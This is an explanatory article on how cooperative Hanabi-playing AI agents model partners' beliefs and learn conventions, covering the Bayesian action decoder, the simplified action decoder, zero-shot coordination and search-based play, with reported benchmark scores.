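# Partner beliefs and arbitrary conventions in Hanabi-playing agents

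## What is Hanabi, and what can an action tell a partner?

Hanabi is a cooperative card game for two to five players. Players hold their cards facing outward, so they see every hand except their own, and they may communicate about the cards only through a limited number of formal hints. The game won the Spiel des Jahres, the German game-of-the-year prize, in 2013. It became a standard problem in artificial intelligence after *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) released free software for it and proposed ways of comparing agents, or programs that choose actions. Most of the agents relevant here learn by reinforcement, which means they play many games and adjust their play toward whatever raised the score. Researchers designed several of them, including the Bayesian action decoder, the simplified action decoder and off-belief learning, with attention to how players interpret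 one another's actions.

### The two-player game

The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and one 5. Each of the two players holds five cards, and together they try to build one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5. A perfect game completes all five stacks and scores 25 points.

On each turn a player must play a card, discard one or give a hint. A played card goes on its colour's stack if it is the next card in the sequence. Otherwise it goes to the discard pile and the team loses one of its three lives. The team regains one hint token when a player discards a card or completes a stack, up to the starting eight. Giving a hint uses one token. The player names a colour or a rank and points to every matching card in the partner's hand, and at least one card must match. After a play or a discard, the player draws a replacement. The game ends when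 all five stacks are complete, when the team loses its third life, or when the deck has run out and each player has had one last turn.

Bard and colleagues count at most 29 hint tokens in a whole game: eight at the start, four from completed stacks and 17 from discards. That is too few to give both the colour and the rank of all 25 cards that have to be played, so good players have to act on cards they have only partly identified.

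Researchers use two methods to score a game that ends because the team runs out of lives. The published rules give the team zero, but much of the older work on agents counts the cards on the stacks. *The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) calls these strict and partial scoring. The difference is small for a strong agent playing with itself. The agent in *Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Song and colleagues, 2019) averages 24.174 points under partial scoring and 23.917 under strict. Weaker teams lose many more points under strict scoring. Of 2,040 recorded games between people and hand-written agents, 57.4% ended on a third failed play, and Fukushima and colleagues report a mean score of 12.1 under partial scoring and 7.2 under strict.

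### What a player can know about their own hand

Players get some information about their own cards by counting. They know what the deck contains, so they can subtract the cards they see in their partner's hand, on the stacks and in the discard pile.

Players also learn from the content of hints. If a partner points to the second and fourth cards and names red, those two are red and the other three are not, regardless of who gave the hint or why. As Foerster and colleagues point out, the content would be just as informative if the partner had chosen the hint at random. Counting and hint content together make up the *literal* (or *grounded*) information.

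A player can also learn from the partner's choice of one action over the others. On a typical turn the partner could have named several other colours or ranks, or played or discarded any of five cards. A player who can work out when the partner would have picked this action learns more about the hidden cards than the rules alone make the action reveal. Hints are the most obvious example, but discards and risky plays can also carry this information, and so can silence. If a partner always warns of a certain danger, a player who gets no warning can infer that the danger is absent.

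### One green card, four readings

Suppose Ana and Ben are starting a game of Hanabi, and Ben sees no green card in Ana's hand. On the first turn, Ana points to exactly one of Ben's cards and says it is green. Should Ben play it?

No stack has begun, so only a 1 will fit. There are ten green cards, all out of Ben's sight, and three of them are 1s. Nothing in the content of the hint favours any of the ten over another, so on literal information the card is playable with probability 3/10. (Had Ben seen two green 1s in Ana's hand and no other green card, eight green cards would remain unseen, one of them a 1, and the figure would be 1/8.)

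Now suppose that Ana and Ben share a rule to name a colour only for playable cards. The card is then playable with probability 1, even though the cards and the hint are the same as before. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) uses the same kind of example, with a green card, to separate a hint's grounded meaning ("green") from the meaning that depends on a shared rule ("playable").

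Bayes' rule covers both readings:

P(hand | action) ∝ P(action | hand, partner's policy) × P(hand)

The last term is the probability Ben gave each possible hand before he considered why Ana acted, based here only on literal information. The middle term is how likely Ana would have been to take this action if Ben held that hand. Her *policy* is the rule she uses to choose an action from what she has observed. The sign ∝ means that Ben multiplies the two terms for each possible hand, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

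Let *a* be the chance that Ana gives this hint when the green card is a 1, and *b* the chance that she gives it when the card is a 2, 3, 4 or 5. Three of the ten green cards are 1s, so after the hint the card is playable with probability 3*a* / (3*a* + 7*b*), which depends only on the ratio of *a* to *b*.

| Ana's policy | *a* : *b* | Chance that the card is playable |
|---|---|---|
| Picks one of Ben's cards at random and names its colour or rank | 1 : 1 | 30% |
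| Gives the hint ten times as readily for a playable card | 10 : 1 | 81% |
| Names colours only for playable cards | 1 : 0 | 100% |
| Names colours only to warn against playing a card | 0 : 1 | 0% |

Ben observes the same thing in all four rows, so he cannot use the formula alone to work out which row he is in. He has to supply Ana's policy himself, from an agreement, from long experience of her play, or from a guess about what a sensible person would do. Hu and colleagues make the general point that a history does not determine what a player should believe unless one also specifies the policy that led to it.

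Assuming the wrong policy for a partner can leave an agent with no possible belief about its hand, rather than just a mistaken one. SmartBot, a hand-written Hanabi program, tracks what everyone can infer on the assumption that all the players are copies of SmartBot. Bard and colleagues note that with other partners it can conclude that one of its own cards has no possible identity, because every candidate is inconsistent with how a SmartBot would have played. In the formula, the middle term is then zero for every hand, so the results can't be rescaled to sum to one.

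A partner who follows the policy in the table's top row reveals nothing beyond literal content. A partner who picks at random among all the *legal* hints reveals slightly more, because a hint must touch a card, so the number of legal hints and the chance of any particular one depend on the hand. When Fukushima and colleagues simulated such partners, the cards played failed between 0.10 and 0.53 percentage points less often than literal information predicts, a difference small enough to ignore for most purposes.

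### Beliefs about beliefs

In this literature, a *belief* is a probability distribution over the cards that a player cannot see. Ben's 30% or 100% is part of one. A *second-order belief* is one player's estimate of what another player believes, and Ana needs something like this if she chooses her hint for its effect. She can see that the card is a green 1, but she has to judge whether Ben, who cannot see it, will think it is playable once she names green, or will keep it.

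With three or more players, people build elaborate moves on this. Bard and colleagues describe one that players call the finesse. Suppose the white stack stands at 1, the red stack is empty, and the third player holds a red 2. The first player tells the third that this card is a 2. The third player is now likely to take it for the white 2, which would fit, and play it by mistake. But the second player, who plays before the third, sees the red 2 and looks for a reason for the hint. The only good explanation is that the second player holds the red 1, probably as the newest card, and should play it unseen so that the red 2 can follow. One hint token then gets two cards played. The finesse depends on the first player predicting the third player's false belief, and on the second player working out that this was the plan.

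Psychologists use *theory of mind* to mean the ability to explain and predict what others do by attributing perspectives, beliefs and intentions to them. Researchers call Hanabi a test of this ability because the hints are too few to convey all the necessary information through their literal meaning alone, so a player has to consider why a partner acted and how the partner will interpret the response. Bard and colleagues observe that even human beginners point out playable cards and confidently play partly identified ones in their first game, though the researchers concede that this is hard to quantify.

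### Conventions, and how arbitrary they are

Ana and Ben's rule about colours is a convention. The philosopher David Lewis gave the standard analysis of the term in 1969, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) reproduces it clause by clause. A regularity in how people act in a recurring situation is a convention when they all conform to it, all expect the others to conform, share roughly the same preferences about how everyone's actions combine, and want everyone to conform if all but one do. There must also be another regularity, incompatible with the first, that they would have wanted everyone to follow if all but one had followed it. Lewis adds that all this must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on.

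The clause about the alternative makes a convention arbitrary. The simplest example is a signalling game that Lewis studied and that *Convention for One* (2026) restates. A sender sees which of two states the world is in and sends one of two signals. A receiver sees only the signal and picks one of two acts. Both earn a point if the act fits the state. Signal *a* can stand for the first state and *b* for the second, or the other way round. Either code earns the point every time if both players use it, but if the sender uses one code and the receiver uses the other, they get every case wrong.

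Hanabi allows codes like that. Foerster and colleagues found that in their trained agent's games, more than 80% of the time when the agent named red or yellow, its partner's next action was to play the newest card. Naming either colour had become a signal to play that card. Since the rules treat all five colours alike, any of the other nine pairs would have worked equally well.

The convention "name a colour only for playable cards" is less arbitrary than that. It has alternatives, such as the one in the last row of the table, but a newcomer might guess it, because tokens are scarce and a card that can be played now is the obvious one to use them on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses some philosophers, including Cailin O'Connor, who treat arbitrariness as a matter of degree because some solutions to a coordination problem are much more likely to emerge than others.

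Lewis's definition also relies on expectations and preferences, and it is far from clear that a trained program has any. Hanabi researchers use "convention" more loosely, for any shared regularity that gives an action a meaning beyond its literal content. Bard and colleagues say that their learning agents never explicitly encode conventions and that talk of an agent's conventions is a convenient abstraction.

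### Familiar partners and strangers

In *self-play*, an agent trains with copies of itself, and researchers most often report its score with those copies. In *cross-play*, it plays with agents from other training runs. The two scores can differ greatly. In tests by Bard and colleagues, separately trained agents scored barely above zero together.

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, asked which training method developers should choose if their separately built agents must cooperate well at first meeting. The developers do not know the games in advance, and they can agree on a method but not on the strategies it produces. This problem is called *zero-shot coordination*, and researchers measure success at it with cross-play, which pairs separately trained agents. In the paper's example, two strangers each pull one of ten levers and earn a point if they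 pull the same one. If the levers are identical, the strangers can only guess, and their expected score is 0.1. Suppose instead that a match on one of the levers is worth only 0.9. An agent trained in self-play will settle on one of the nine levers still worth 1, and a stranger trained the same way will probably settle on a different one. The 0.9 lever is the better choice because it is the only one that both can single out without having talked.

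*Ad hoc teamwork* is an older and broader problem than zero-shot coordination. In *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*, Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2010) called for an agent that can work with teammates it has never met, regardless of who designed them or whether they expected a newcomer. They proposed testing a candidate by substituting it for a random member of a competent team and recording the score, over many teams and tasks. The candidate may study its teammates and adapt to them, whereas zero-shot coordination in its pure form leaves no time for either.

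An agent can score highly in self-play in two different ways. It may estimate what its partner believes and choose the hint that will change that belief usefully. Or it may have a fixed habit of naming red in certain situations, and a partner with the matching habit of playing its newest card. Computing beliefs doesn't rule out an arbitrary code, because the agent receiving a hint can decode it with Bayes' rule if it has the right policy for the agent that gave it. The question is whether the conventions these agents learn rest on a model of what the partner believes or are private codes that only their training partners can read.

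## How does the Bayesian action decoder compute what partners can infer?

The Bayesian action decoder, or BAD, applies Bayes' rule to every action in a game. After each turn, it calculates which hidden cards would have led the player to act that way and updates the cards' probabilities accordingly. This calculation requires the acting player's policy, which BAD has because both players run the same program.

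### Beliefs about beliefs about beliefs

Suppose Ana wants to choose a hint by predicting what Ben will believe after hearing it. Ben works out what he might hold partly by subtracting Ana's cards from the deck. Ana can't see those cards, so she first needs a belief about her own hand. Part of her evidence is how Ben has acted so far, and to interpret his actions she has to know what he believed at the time, including what he believed about her beliefs, and so on with no natural end.

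*A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011) builds the chain into its model. Each agent holds beliefs about its surroundings and about the other agents, including what they believe about everyone else, to any depth. As a result, a program can approximate the best plan more and more closely but can't compute it exactly, so the paper also defines a version that stops at a fixed depth. *Simplified Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hu and Foerster, 2019) describes the same difficulty in Hanabi. A program could in principle compute Ana's own belief from everything she sees. But once her actions depend on that belief, Ben needs beliefs about it to interpret her, and these higher-order beliefs take a prohibitive amount of computation.

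BAD computes a *public belief*, which is the distribution over all hidden cards given only what every player has observed. In two-player Hanabi, it covers both hands and is based on the stacks, the discard pile, the tokens, the hints and the actions so far. Because both players see all of this evidence, each can run the same calculation and get the same answer, without having to estimate what the other's copy of the belief contains.

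Sokota, Lockhart and colleagues (2021) relate public knowledge to common knowledge in *Solving Common-Payoff Games with Approximate Policy Iteration*. A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end, so working out what is common knowledge can require a lot of computation. Public knowledge is the part of common knowledge that comes from open announcements, and a program can compute it easily.

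### How a player acts on a public belief

A player who acted on the public belief alone would ignore the partner's hand, which is the main thing she can see and her partner can't. Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012) solved this problem for control engineering in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*. In their setting, several controllers, such as those in a sensor network, share some of their information and keep the rest private. They imagine a coordinator who sees only the shared information. The right action depends on what each controller sees privately, so the coordinator gives each controller a rule that assigns an action to every private observation the controller might make, instead of picking the actions directly.

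In their smallest example, two controllers see one shared bit, each also sees a private bit, and each then chooses action 0 or 1. A strategy specifies an action for each of the four combinations of shared and private bit, so each controller has 2⁴ = 16 strategies and there are 16 × 16 = 256 pairs to compare. The coordinator already knows the shared bit, so it only needs to choose a rule for each controller that maps the private bit to an action. There are four such rules per controller, which gives 4 × 4 = 16 pairs to compare for each value of the shared bit, or 32 in all. The result is just as good, because choosing the best pair of rules for each value of the shared bit amounts to choosing the best pair of strategies.

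Foerster and colleagues call such a rule a *partial policy*. In two-player Hanabi, Ana's private observation is Ben's hand, so her partial policy assigns an action to every hand that Ben might hold. Ana looks up the hand she sees and takes the action listed there. Ben doesn't know which hand she looked up, but he has the same list, so her action narrows down what his cards could be. Each player runs an identical copy of the program on the same public information, so they don't need a real coordinator.

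This turns a game for two players into a decision problem for one imaginary player, the *public belief Markov decision process*. (A Markov decision process is the standard model in reinforcement learning: a decision maker observes a state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state.) The state here consists of the public belief and the public features of the game, such as the stacks and tokens. The action is an entire partial policy. The reward is the average number of points that the partial policy earns over the possible hidden cards, weighted by the public belief. The next state contains the updated belief:

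new *B*(*h*) ∝ 1[*p*(*h*) = *u*] × *B*(*h*)

Here *h* is a hand the acting player might have seen, *B*(*h*) is its probability before the action, *p* is the partial policy and *u* is the action everyone observed. The bracketed term equals 1 if *p* assigns *u* to *h*, and 0 otherwise. The update rules out every hand that would have led to a different action and rescales the probabilities of the rest to add up to 1. This is the formula from the green-card example, except that the chance of the action given the hand is now always 0 or 1.

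### A two-card example

Foerster and colleagues first tested an exact version of BAD on a game small enough to follow by hand. Two players each hold one of two cards and see only their own. The first player takes one of three actions, and the second player sees that action before also taking one of three. The score depends on both cards and both actions. Hu and Foerster note that the players can always get 8 points without communicating, by both taking the second of their three actions, and that they can get 10 for every pair of cards if the first player's action conveys her card.

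Suppose the two cards are equally likely, and the first player holds card 1 and takes action A. At least two partial policies would lead to this:

| Action with card 1 | Action with card 2 | Public belief in card 1 after A |
|---|---|---|
| A | B | 100% |
| A | A | 50% |

Both rows have the same card and the same action, and differ only in what the first player would have done with the card she doesn't hold. That difference determines what her partner learns. A partial policy assigns one of three actions to each of the two cards, so there are nine possible policies. Her partner can infer her card from her action under the six policies that assign the two cards different actions, but learns nothing about it under the other three.

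The paper's term for the actions not taken is *counterfactual actions*. They affect what happens next, unlike in an ordinary decision problem, because the next state includes the belief, which depends on the whole partial policy.

BAD's way of exploring also makes codes easier to learn. An agent that learns by trial and error has to vary its actions, but random variation makes them hard for a partner to interpret. BAD instead draws a whole partial policy at random, both players know which one it drew, and the acting player follows it exactly. If a new partial policy uses B for card 2, the second player's belief reflects this the first time B appears, so she doesn't have to work out the code from many examples of the first player's behaviour.

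In the two-card game, BAD clearly outscored a standard learning method that had no such belief. BAD averaged around 9.5 points, according to Hu and Foerster. Foerster and colleagues also tried training that reinforced the counterfactual actions along with the one taken, but this added little.

### Scaling up to Hanabi

Two-player Hanabi begins with about 6.2 × 10¹³ possible pairs of hands. Ana could see any of several million hands, and a partial policy must assign one of up to 20 actions to each. Writing out even one partial policy in full would take a lot of work, and comparing all of them is infeasible.

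BAD uses a neural network instead of writing out the list. The network takes the public state and one possible hand as input and returns a probability for each action. The players turn these probabilities into definite actions using random numbers from a seed they share before the game. With the same seed, both copies of the program pick the same action for the same hand, so Ben can check what Ana would have done on seeing any hand he might hold. Foerster and colleagues compare this to the common ways of reasoning that people bring to card games. In the final tests, they sharpened the probabilities so much that the network would nearly always pick its most probable action, so the seed can have made little difference there and the partners mainly needed to share the network.

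The program also can't store a probability for every pair of hands, so it simplifies the belief by storing a separate distribution for each of the ten cards and treating the cards as independent. They aren't quite independent. The deck has only one red 5, for example, so if Ana holds it, Ben doesn't. The paper uses three versions of this per-card belief, each based on more of the evidence than the last.

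The V0 belief multiplies two numbers for each identity a card might have. One is the number of copies that nobody has played or discarded, and the other is 1 if the hints about that card allow the identity and 0 if they don't. Suppose no stack has begun, and hints have shown that one of Ana's cards is the red 5 and that none of her other cards is red. She now gives Ben a red hint that points to exactly one of his cards. V0 counts all ten red cards as candidates for Ben's card, including the 5 that Ana holds, so it gives the card a 3/10 probability of being playable.

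The V1 belief corrects this. For each card, it subtracts the copies that the current belief assigns to the other cards, and it repeats the calculation until the values stop changing or it reaches a set number of iterations. In the example, it places the red 5 in Ana's hand, which leaves nine candidates for Ben's card and raises the probability to 3/9. Both V0 and V1 contain only literal information.

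The V2 belief adds what the players can infer from the choice of action. BAD samples many hands from its current belief and checks what the partial policy would have done with each. For each possible identity of each card, it finds the share of matching hands that would have led to the observed action. It multiplies the identity's weight by that share and by the corresponding shares from earlier turns.

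Suppose the partial policy would have named red in every sampled hand where Ben's red card is a 1, and in a tenth of those where it is a 2, 3 or 4. (This share can be between 0 and 1 because the action depends on the whole hand.) Three of the nine candidates are 1s, so the card is now playable with probability 3 / (3 + 6 × 0.1), or 83%.

Foerster and colleagues sampled 3,000 hands per update in training and 20,000 in the final tests. Sampling from per-card distributions can produce impossible hands, such as one with two red 5s, so in training the program drew five times as many hands as it needed and kept the first 3,000 legal ones. The final V2 belief is a mixture of 99% the Bayesian calculation and 1% V1, which the researchers added for stability. The V1 portion also keeps the probability of each identity above zero as long as literal information allows that identity, so BAD, unlike SmartBot,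 can't end up with a card that has no possible identity.

### What the Bayesian update was worth

Hanabi programs interpreted their partners' actions before BAD did. Bard and colleagues trace the published work back to 2015, when Hirotaka Osawa found that simulated players that tried to recognise their partner's intentions did better than players with fixed strategies. Osawa wrote the rules for recognising intentions by hand, and his players scored about 8 points lower than BAD.

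The BAD paper mainly compares its agent with two recurrent networks, which use memory to carry information from turn to turn. One received the V0 belief as input and the other received V1, and neither had the Bayesian update. Each learning agent played 100,000 test games under partial scoring.

| Agent | Mean score | Perfect games |
|---|---|---|
| SmartBot (hand-written) | 23.09 | 29.5% |
| FireFlower (hand-written) | 23.37 | 52.6% |
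| Recurrent network with V0 | 23.622 | 36.5% |
| Recurrent network with V1 | 23.919 | 47.5% |
| BAD | 24.174 | 58.6% |

BAD leads on both measures, and it needed fewer training steps than either recurrent network (16.3 billion, against 20.2 and 21.1 billion). But the V1 network, which only keeps better track of literal information, already achieves slightly more than half of BAD's 0.55-point lead over the V0 network. The remaining quarter of a point doesn't measure the Bayesian update alone, because the networks also differ in design. BAD's network has no memory, so it can use information from earlier turns only through the public belief and the public features. Each figure also comes from the best agent in a large population, and a typical agent might have done worse.

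Foerster and colleagues concluded that explicit beliefs work better than the implicit ones a recurrent network forms, but Hu and Foerster's results soon contradicted this. They trained recurrent agents without the Bayesian update, and the best of their plain baselines averaged 23.97 under strict scoring, against 23.92 for BAD, which was at a disadvantage because it had trained under partial scoring. Their simplified action decoder, which also computes no beliefs from actions, reached 24.08.

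Explicit beliefs proved useful for planning during play. In *Improving Policies via Search in Cooperative Partially Observable Games*, Lerer, Hu and colleagues (2020) started from a policy the players had agreed on and searched for better actions as the game went on, which raised the record score to 24.61.

Some of BAD's weakness comes from its approximations, not from the idea of a public belief. Sokota and colleagues compared learning methods on six very small games, the Tiny Hanabi Suite. A simple learner that used exact public beliefs found the best possible pair of strategies in all six games, while five methods without public beliefs each did so in at most four. BAD fails on at least one of the six, which the researchers attribute to the approximations that let it handle a game as large as Hanabi.

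Foerster and colleagues compared the three beliefs with the true hands during BAD's games to see how much the players learned from conventions. They measured cross-entropy, which is low when a belief gives the actual card a high probability. V1 was somewhat better than V0, and V2 was much better than both. They estimate that BAD's players get roughly 40% of their information about the cards from conventions, and the rest from hint content and card counting.

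The paper also describes the result as 40% less uncertainty than literal information leaves, which is a different quantity. A random card from a full deck carries about 4.6 bits of uncertainty. If literal information reduced this to 2 bits and conventions reduced it further to 1.2, conventions would have removed 40% of the uncertainty that literal information left, but supplied only 0.8 of the 3.4 bits that the players learned, or about a quarter. It is safer to read the 40% as the reduction in the uncertainty that literal information left.

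### Red, yellow and the rest of the code

In BAD's best-documented convention, when one player named red or yellow, the other played their newest card next in over 80% of cases. The public belief update explains this. If the partial policy names red mainly for hands whose newest card is playable, then naming red rules out most hands whose newest card isn't playable. The red cards themselves may be elsewhere in the hand.

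Foerster and colleagues found that all their highest-performing agents used two colours to mean "play your newest card". The convention is efficient because players usually know least about their newest card, and one hint token is enough to get it played. The newest card was played after 80% of these hints, but that figure would mean more next to the rate after other hints, since the agent mostly plays and discards from the newest end of its hand anyway. White and blue hints had a weaker association with discarding the newest card, which followed in over 25% of cases.

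David Wu, who wrote FireFlower, looked at some of BAD's games, and the paper includes his comments as anecdotal evidence. He noticed that the agents discard their newest card by default, so a player has to warn the partner when that card is valuable. Naming green without touching the newest card seemed to be one such warning, possibly reserved for 5s. The agents gave these warnings so consistently that after almost any other action, the partner concluded that the newest card was neither a 5 nor the last copy of a card the team still needed. But if both players knew that the partner also held a useless card, the partner would discard that one first, and the lack of a warning no longer meant much. So at least this part of the code depends on what the players already know and isn't just a fixed response to a colour.

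Wu could make sense of most of the hints. He pointed out that a program's conventions could, in principle, change with the turn number in a cycle of three, but that BAD's were not like this. A few were odd. In one game, a player's discard implied that a card in the partner's hand was almost certainly red, though neither player could use this information immediately.

The choice of red and yellow is still arbitrary, and methods based on public beliefs are particularly good at finding arbitrary codes. Sokota and colleagues show this with the game Trade Comm. Two players each receive one of 12 items, each sends one of 12 messages, and both then privately request a trade. They earn a point only if both requests match the items they hold. The messages have no built-in meaning, so each player can pair them with the items in 12!, or about 479 million, equally good ways, and the partner has to know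 which pairing is in use. Their method, CAPI, uses public beliefs and avoids BAD's assumption that cards are independent, though it can't handle a game as large as Hanabi. In Trade Comm, CAPI found a perfect strategy in 30 of 32 runs, while none of the five methods without public beliefs found one in any run.

### Whose belief is it?

The public belief is correct only if every player follows the policy that the update assumes. The update can interpret an arbitrary code, but only because that code is already part of the program. Foerster and colleagues state explicitly that the agents know one another's policies, which is reasonable for agents that trained together. In the two-card game, suppose the partner uses B for card 1 and A for card 2, while the program assumes the opposite. When the partner plays A, the program becomes certain that the partner holds card 1, but the partner holds card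 2. The calculation is correct given the assumed policy, and the program couldn't detect the problem from that single action. How often this happens with independently trained partners, and how much it hurts performance, are empirical questions.

Even with the right policy, the public belief differs from what the partner believes. When Ana named green in the earlier example, the public probability that Ben's card was playable was 3/10. Ben could also see Ana's hand, so his own probability was 1/8 if her only green cards were two 1s, and 3/9 if her only green card was a 4. The public belief was the same in both cases because Ana's cards aren't public. It is the average of the beliefs Ben might have, weighted by how likely each of Ana's possible hands is. Ana can compute that average, but she can't tell which of those beliefs Ben holds.

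An exact public belief would still let Ben recover his own belief, because it would contain a probability for every combination of the two hands, and he could keep only the combinations that match the hand he sees. BAD's per-card version doesn't allow this, because it stores the cards as if they were independent. The network also receives the partner's hand as an input when it chooses an action, so it may learn to make some of the correction.

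BAD computes explicitly how an action changes the public belief, but only after the player has acted. To choose an action, it uses a network that has learned from experience which actions tend to lead to higher scores in a given public state. It doesn't predict what the partner would believe after each possible hint and pick the best one. Wu describes an endgame in which both players knew what they needed to play, but one gave a hint whose main effect was to shift the public belief about a card away from the truth. The partner then discarded a useful 4. This was a single game, and Wu suspected that late mistakes lose too few points for training to correct them. Still, a player who chose hints by their effect on the partner's belief would have had no reason to give that one.

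Hu and Foerster object that the method's sampling takes a lot of computation, its belief calculation requires expert knowledge of how the game works, and the whole approach depends on common knowledge. A neural network that learned to produce beliefs could replace the hand-built calculations, but it would still have to account for the partner's policy. Sokota, Hu and colleagues say in *A Fine tuning Approach to Belief State Modeling* that in some settings with several agents, the belief model would need the policies as input, and that nobody had yet shown this to work.

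## How can an agent learn informative actions without computing beliefs?

An agent that learns by trial and error has to take some random actions, which its partner can't distinguish from meaningful ones. BAD solves this problem by drawing whole partial policies at random, but this method depends on a public belief. Hu and Foerster designed the simplified action decoder (SAD) to solve the same problem without a public belief.

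### How random actions blur a signal

SAD explores with a standard method called ε-greedy. With probability ε (epsilon), the agent picks an action at random. Otherwise it takes its *greedy* action, the one it currently rates highest.

Suppose Ana has 20 possible actions and ε is 0.2. Ben gives a probability of 0.05 to one particular hidden state, and naming red is Ana's greedy action in that state and in no other. Ana now names red. If she never explored, Ben could be certain of the state. Since she does explore, he has to consider two cases:

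- If the state holds, she names red with probability 0.8 + 0.2/20 = 0.81.
- If it doesn't, she names red only by accident, with probability 0.2/20 = 0.01.

Bayes' rule then gives

0.81 × 0.05 / (0.81 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 0.95) = 0.81

So almost one in five of these hints is an accident. The share is higher when the hint signals a rarer state. If the state's prior probability were 0.01, the same hint would raise it to only 0.45.

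Accidental hints caused by exploration can stop a convention from forming. If Ben plays a card because of a hint that is accidental more than half the time, he will often lose a life, so training may teach him to ignore the hint. Ana then gains nothing by giving it. Bard and colleagues switched off exploration in one of their agents after a short initial phase. This removes the accidental hints, but it also stops the agent from deliberately trying anything new.

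### Showing partners the greedy action

To interpret Ana's behaviour, Ben needs to know which action she rated highest, even if she plays a different one. During training, SAD therefore produces two actions on each turn. Ana plays the one chosen with exploration, and on the next turn her teammates receive her greedy action, the one she rated highest, as an extra input.

The greedy action and the action taken are usually the same. But suppose Ana's greedy action is to name red, and a random draw makes her discard a card instead. Ben sees the discard and its effects on the game, and he also receives "name red" as an input. The greedy action depends only on what Ana has observed, so he can use it as evidence about his hand that the random draw hasn't affected. In the example above, knowing the greedy action would raise the probability of the hidden state to 1.

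In a real game, this input would be an illegal private channel. SAD doesn't need a private channel after training, because the agents stop exploring. The action Ben sees is then always the greedy one, so the program copies it into the extra input.

Hu and Foerster first tried this on the two-card game from the BAD paper, where a perfect code earns 10 points. A simple learner averaged about 9.5. With the greedy action as an extra input, it averaged 9.97 over 100 training runs.

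The extra input contains no explanation of what the action means, so Ben's network has to learn the meaning from the scores that follow. Any code that both players learn will work, and the method doesn't favour one that a stranger could guess.

### How the agent rates its actions

SAD uses a neural network to estimate a *Q-value* for each action: the points the team can expect from now on if the player takes that action and everyone acts greedily afterwards. Training adjusts the network toward

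Q(situation, action) = average of [points now + 0.999 × highest Q in the next situation]

The factor 0.999 makes later points count very slightly less than immediate ones.

A player never sees the whole situation, so the network is recurrent. Its inputs include BAD's V0 belief, a literal belief that doesn't account for what a partner's choice of action implies. The network's memory has to capture those implications. Hu and Foerster expect it to learn an implicit summary of what the history reveals about the hidden cards, though they think the summary is unlikely to match an exact belief.

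In the simplest version of this method, *independent Q-learning*, each player learns separate values and treats the partner as part of the environment. Ana's estimate of a hint's value then partly reflects Ben's random mistakes, because the formula picks the best next action for her but not for him. SAD instead uses a *value decomposition network*, which trains the players together to estimate a single team value, the sum of one Q-value per player. Each Q-value depends on only one player's observations and action, so the players can maximise the sum by each choosing their own highest-valued action.

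### Predicting one's own cards

Hu and Foerster also tested an optional *auxiliary task*, an extra prediction that the network learns alongside the Q-values. The network labels each card in the player's own hand as playable, discardable or unknown. The training program can check these labels because it has the true hands. It averages the prediction error over the cards and adds the result to the error in the Q-values.

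This task trains Ben's network to interpret hints about his own cards, but not Ana's network to estimate what Ben believes. For that, her network would have to learn to predict Ben's answer, including when he is wrong. Although both players run the same network, Ana can't feed it Ben's observations and read off his prediction, because his observations include her hand, which she can't see. Good performance on the auxiliary task is therefore evidence only of first-order knowledge. Whether the network also estimates the partner's belief has to be tested separately.

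### What each part added

For each method and number of players, Hu and Foerster trained 13 agents and tested each one in 100,000 games with copies of itself. These results date from 2019–2020. The table gives the average score of the 13 agents under strict scoring, with the share of perfect games in brackets.

| Method | 2 players | 3 players | 4 players | 5 players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent Q-learning | 23.77 (43.9%) | 23.02 (26.2%) | 21.99 (10.2%) | 20.60 (2.3%) |
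| Team value | 23.83 (45.0%) | 23.71 (41.2%) | 23.03 (23.6%) | 21.18 (2.3%) |
| SAD (team value and greedy input) | 23.87 (47.9%) | 23.69 (41.1%) | 23.27 (29.4%) | 22.06 (7.2%) |
| SAD with auxiliary task | 24.02 (54.4%) | 23.56 (40.8%) | 22.78 (20.8%) | 21.47 (2.9%) |

The effect of the greedy input is the difference between the second and third rows. It is 0.04 points with two players, slightly negative with three, 0.24 with four and 0.88 with five. Hu and Foerster report a significant improvement in average score, perfect games or both for two, four and five players. Judging by their standard errors, the improvement is clear only for five players, where it is more than three standard errors on both measures. With two and four players, it is less than two standard errors.

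Light exploration may be one reason for the small two-player gain. The highest ε in the Hanabi training was 0.1, and most of the parallel games used a much lower value, so there was less exploration noise to remove than in the example with ε = 0.2. But the five-player agents explored on the same schedule, so this can't be the whole explanation.

The auxiliary task made the larger difference with two players, adding 0.15 points, but it lowered the average score for every other team size. Hu and Foerster do not explain why. Learning a team value helped most with three and four players.

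Among single agents, SAD with the auxiliary task set the two-player record of 24.08, and SAD without it set the four- and five-player records of 23.81 and 23.01. The best three-player agent used only the team value and scored 23.99. The previous best learned agents had scored 20.24, 21.57 and 16.80 for three, four and five players.

Hand-written programs still did better with larger teams by using *hat coding*, a method named after a family of logic puzzles, which lets one hint instruct every partner at once. Suppose every hand corresponds to one of eight numbered instructions. Ana adds up the numbers for all her partners' hands, divides by eight and gives the hint that stands for the remainder. Each partner can see the other partners' hands, so they subtract those numbers from the remainder, modulo eight, to get their own. A hat-coding program called WTFWThat averages 24.89 with five players,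 and according to Lerer and colleagues it doesn't use the hints' literal content. So agents can get a near-perfect self-play score by following an agreed code, without modelling what their partners believe.

### Search brings explicit beliefs back

A trained SAD agent makes each decision with one pass through its network. An agent using SPARTA, the search method of Lerer and colleagues, simulates the consequences of its options before choosing one. It starts from an agreed policy, the *blueprint*, which can be a trained network or a hand-written program.

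In the basic version, only one player searches. If that player is Ana, she proceeds as follows:

1. She lists every hand she might hold, with probabilities based on card counts and hints.
2. Whenever Ben acts, she runs his blueprint on what he would have seen for each hand on the list, and removes the hands that would have led him to act differently.
3. On her own turn, she samples hands from the list. For each possible action, she simulates the rest of the game many times with both players following the blueprint.
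4. She takes the action with the highest average score if it beats the blueprint's choice by more than 0.05 points. Otherwise she follows the blueprint.

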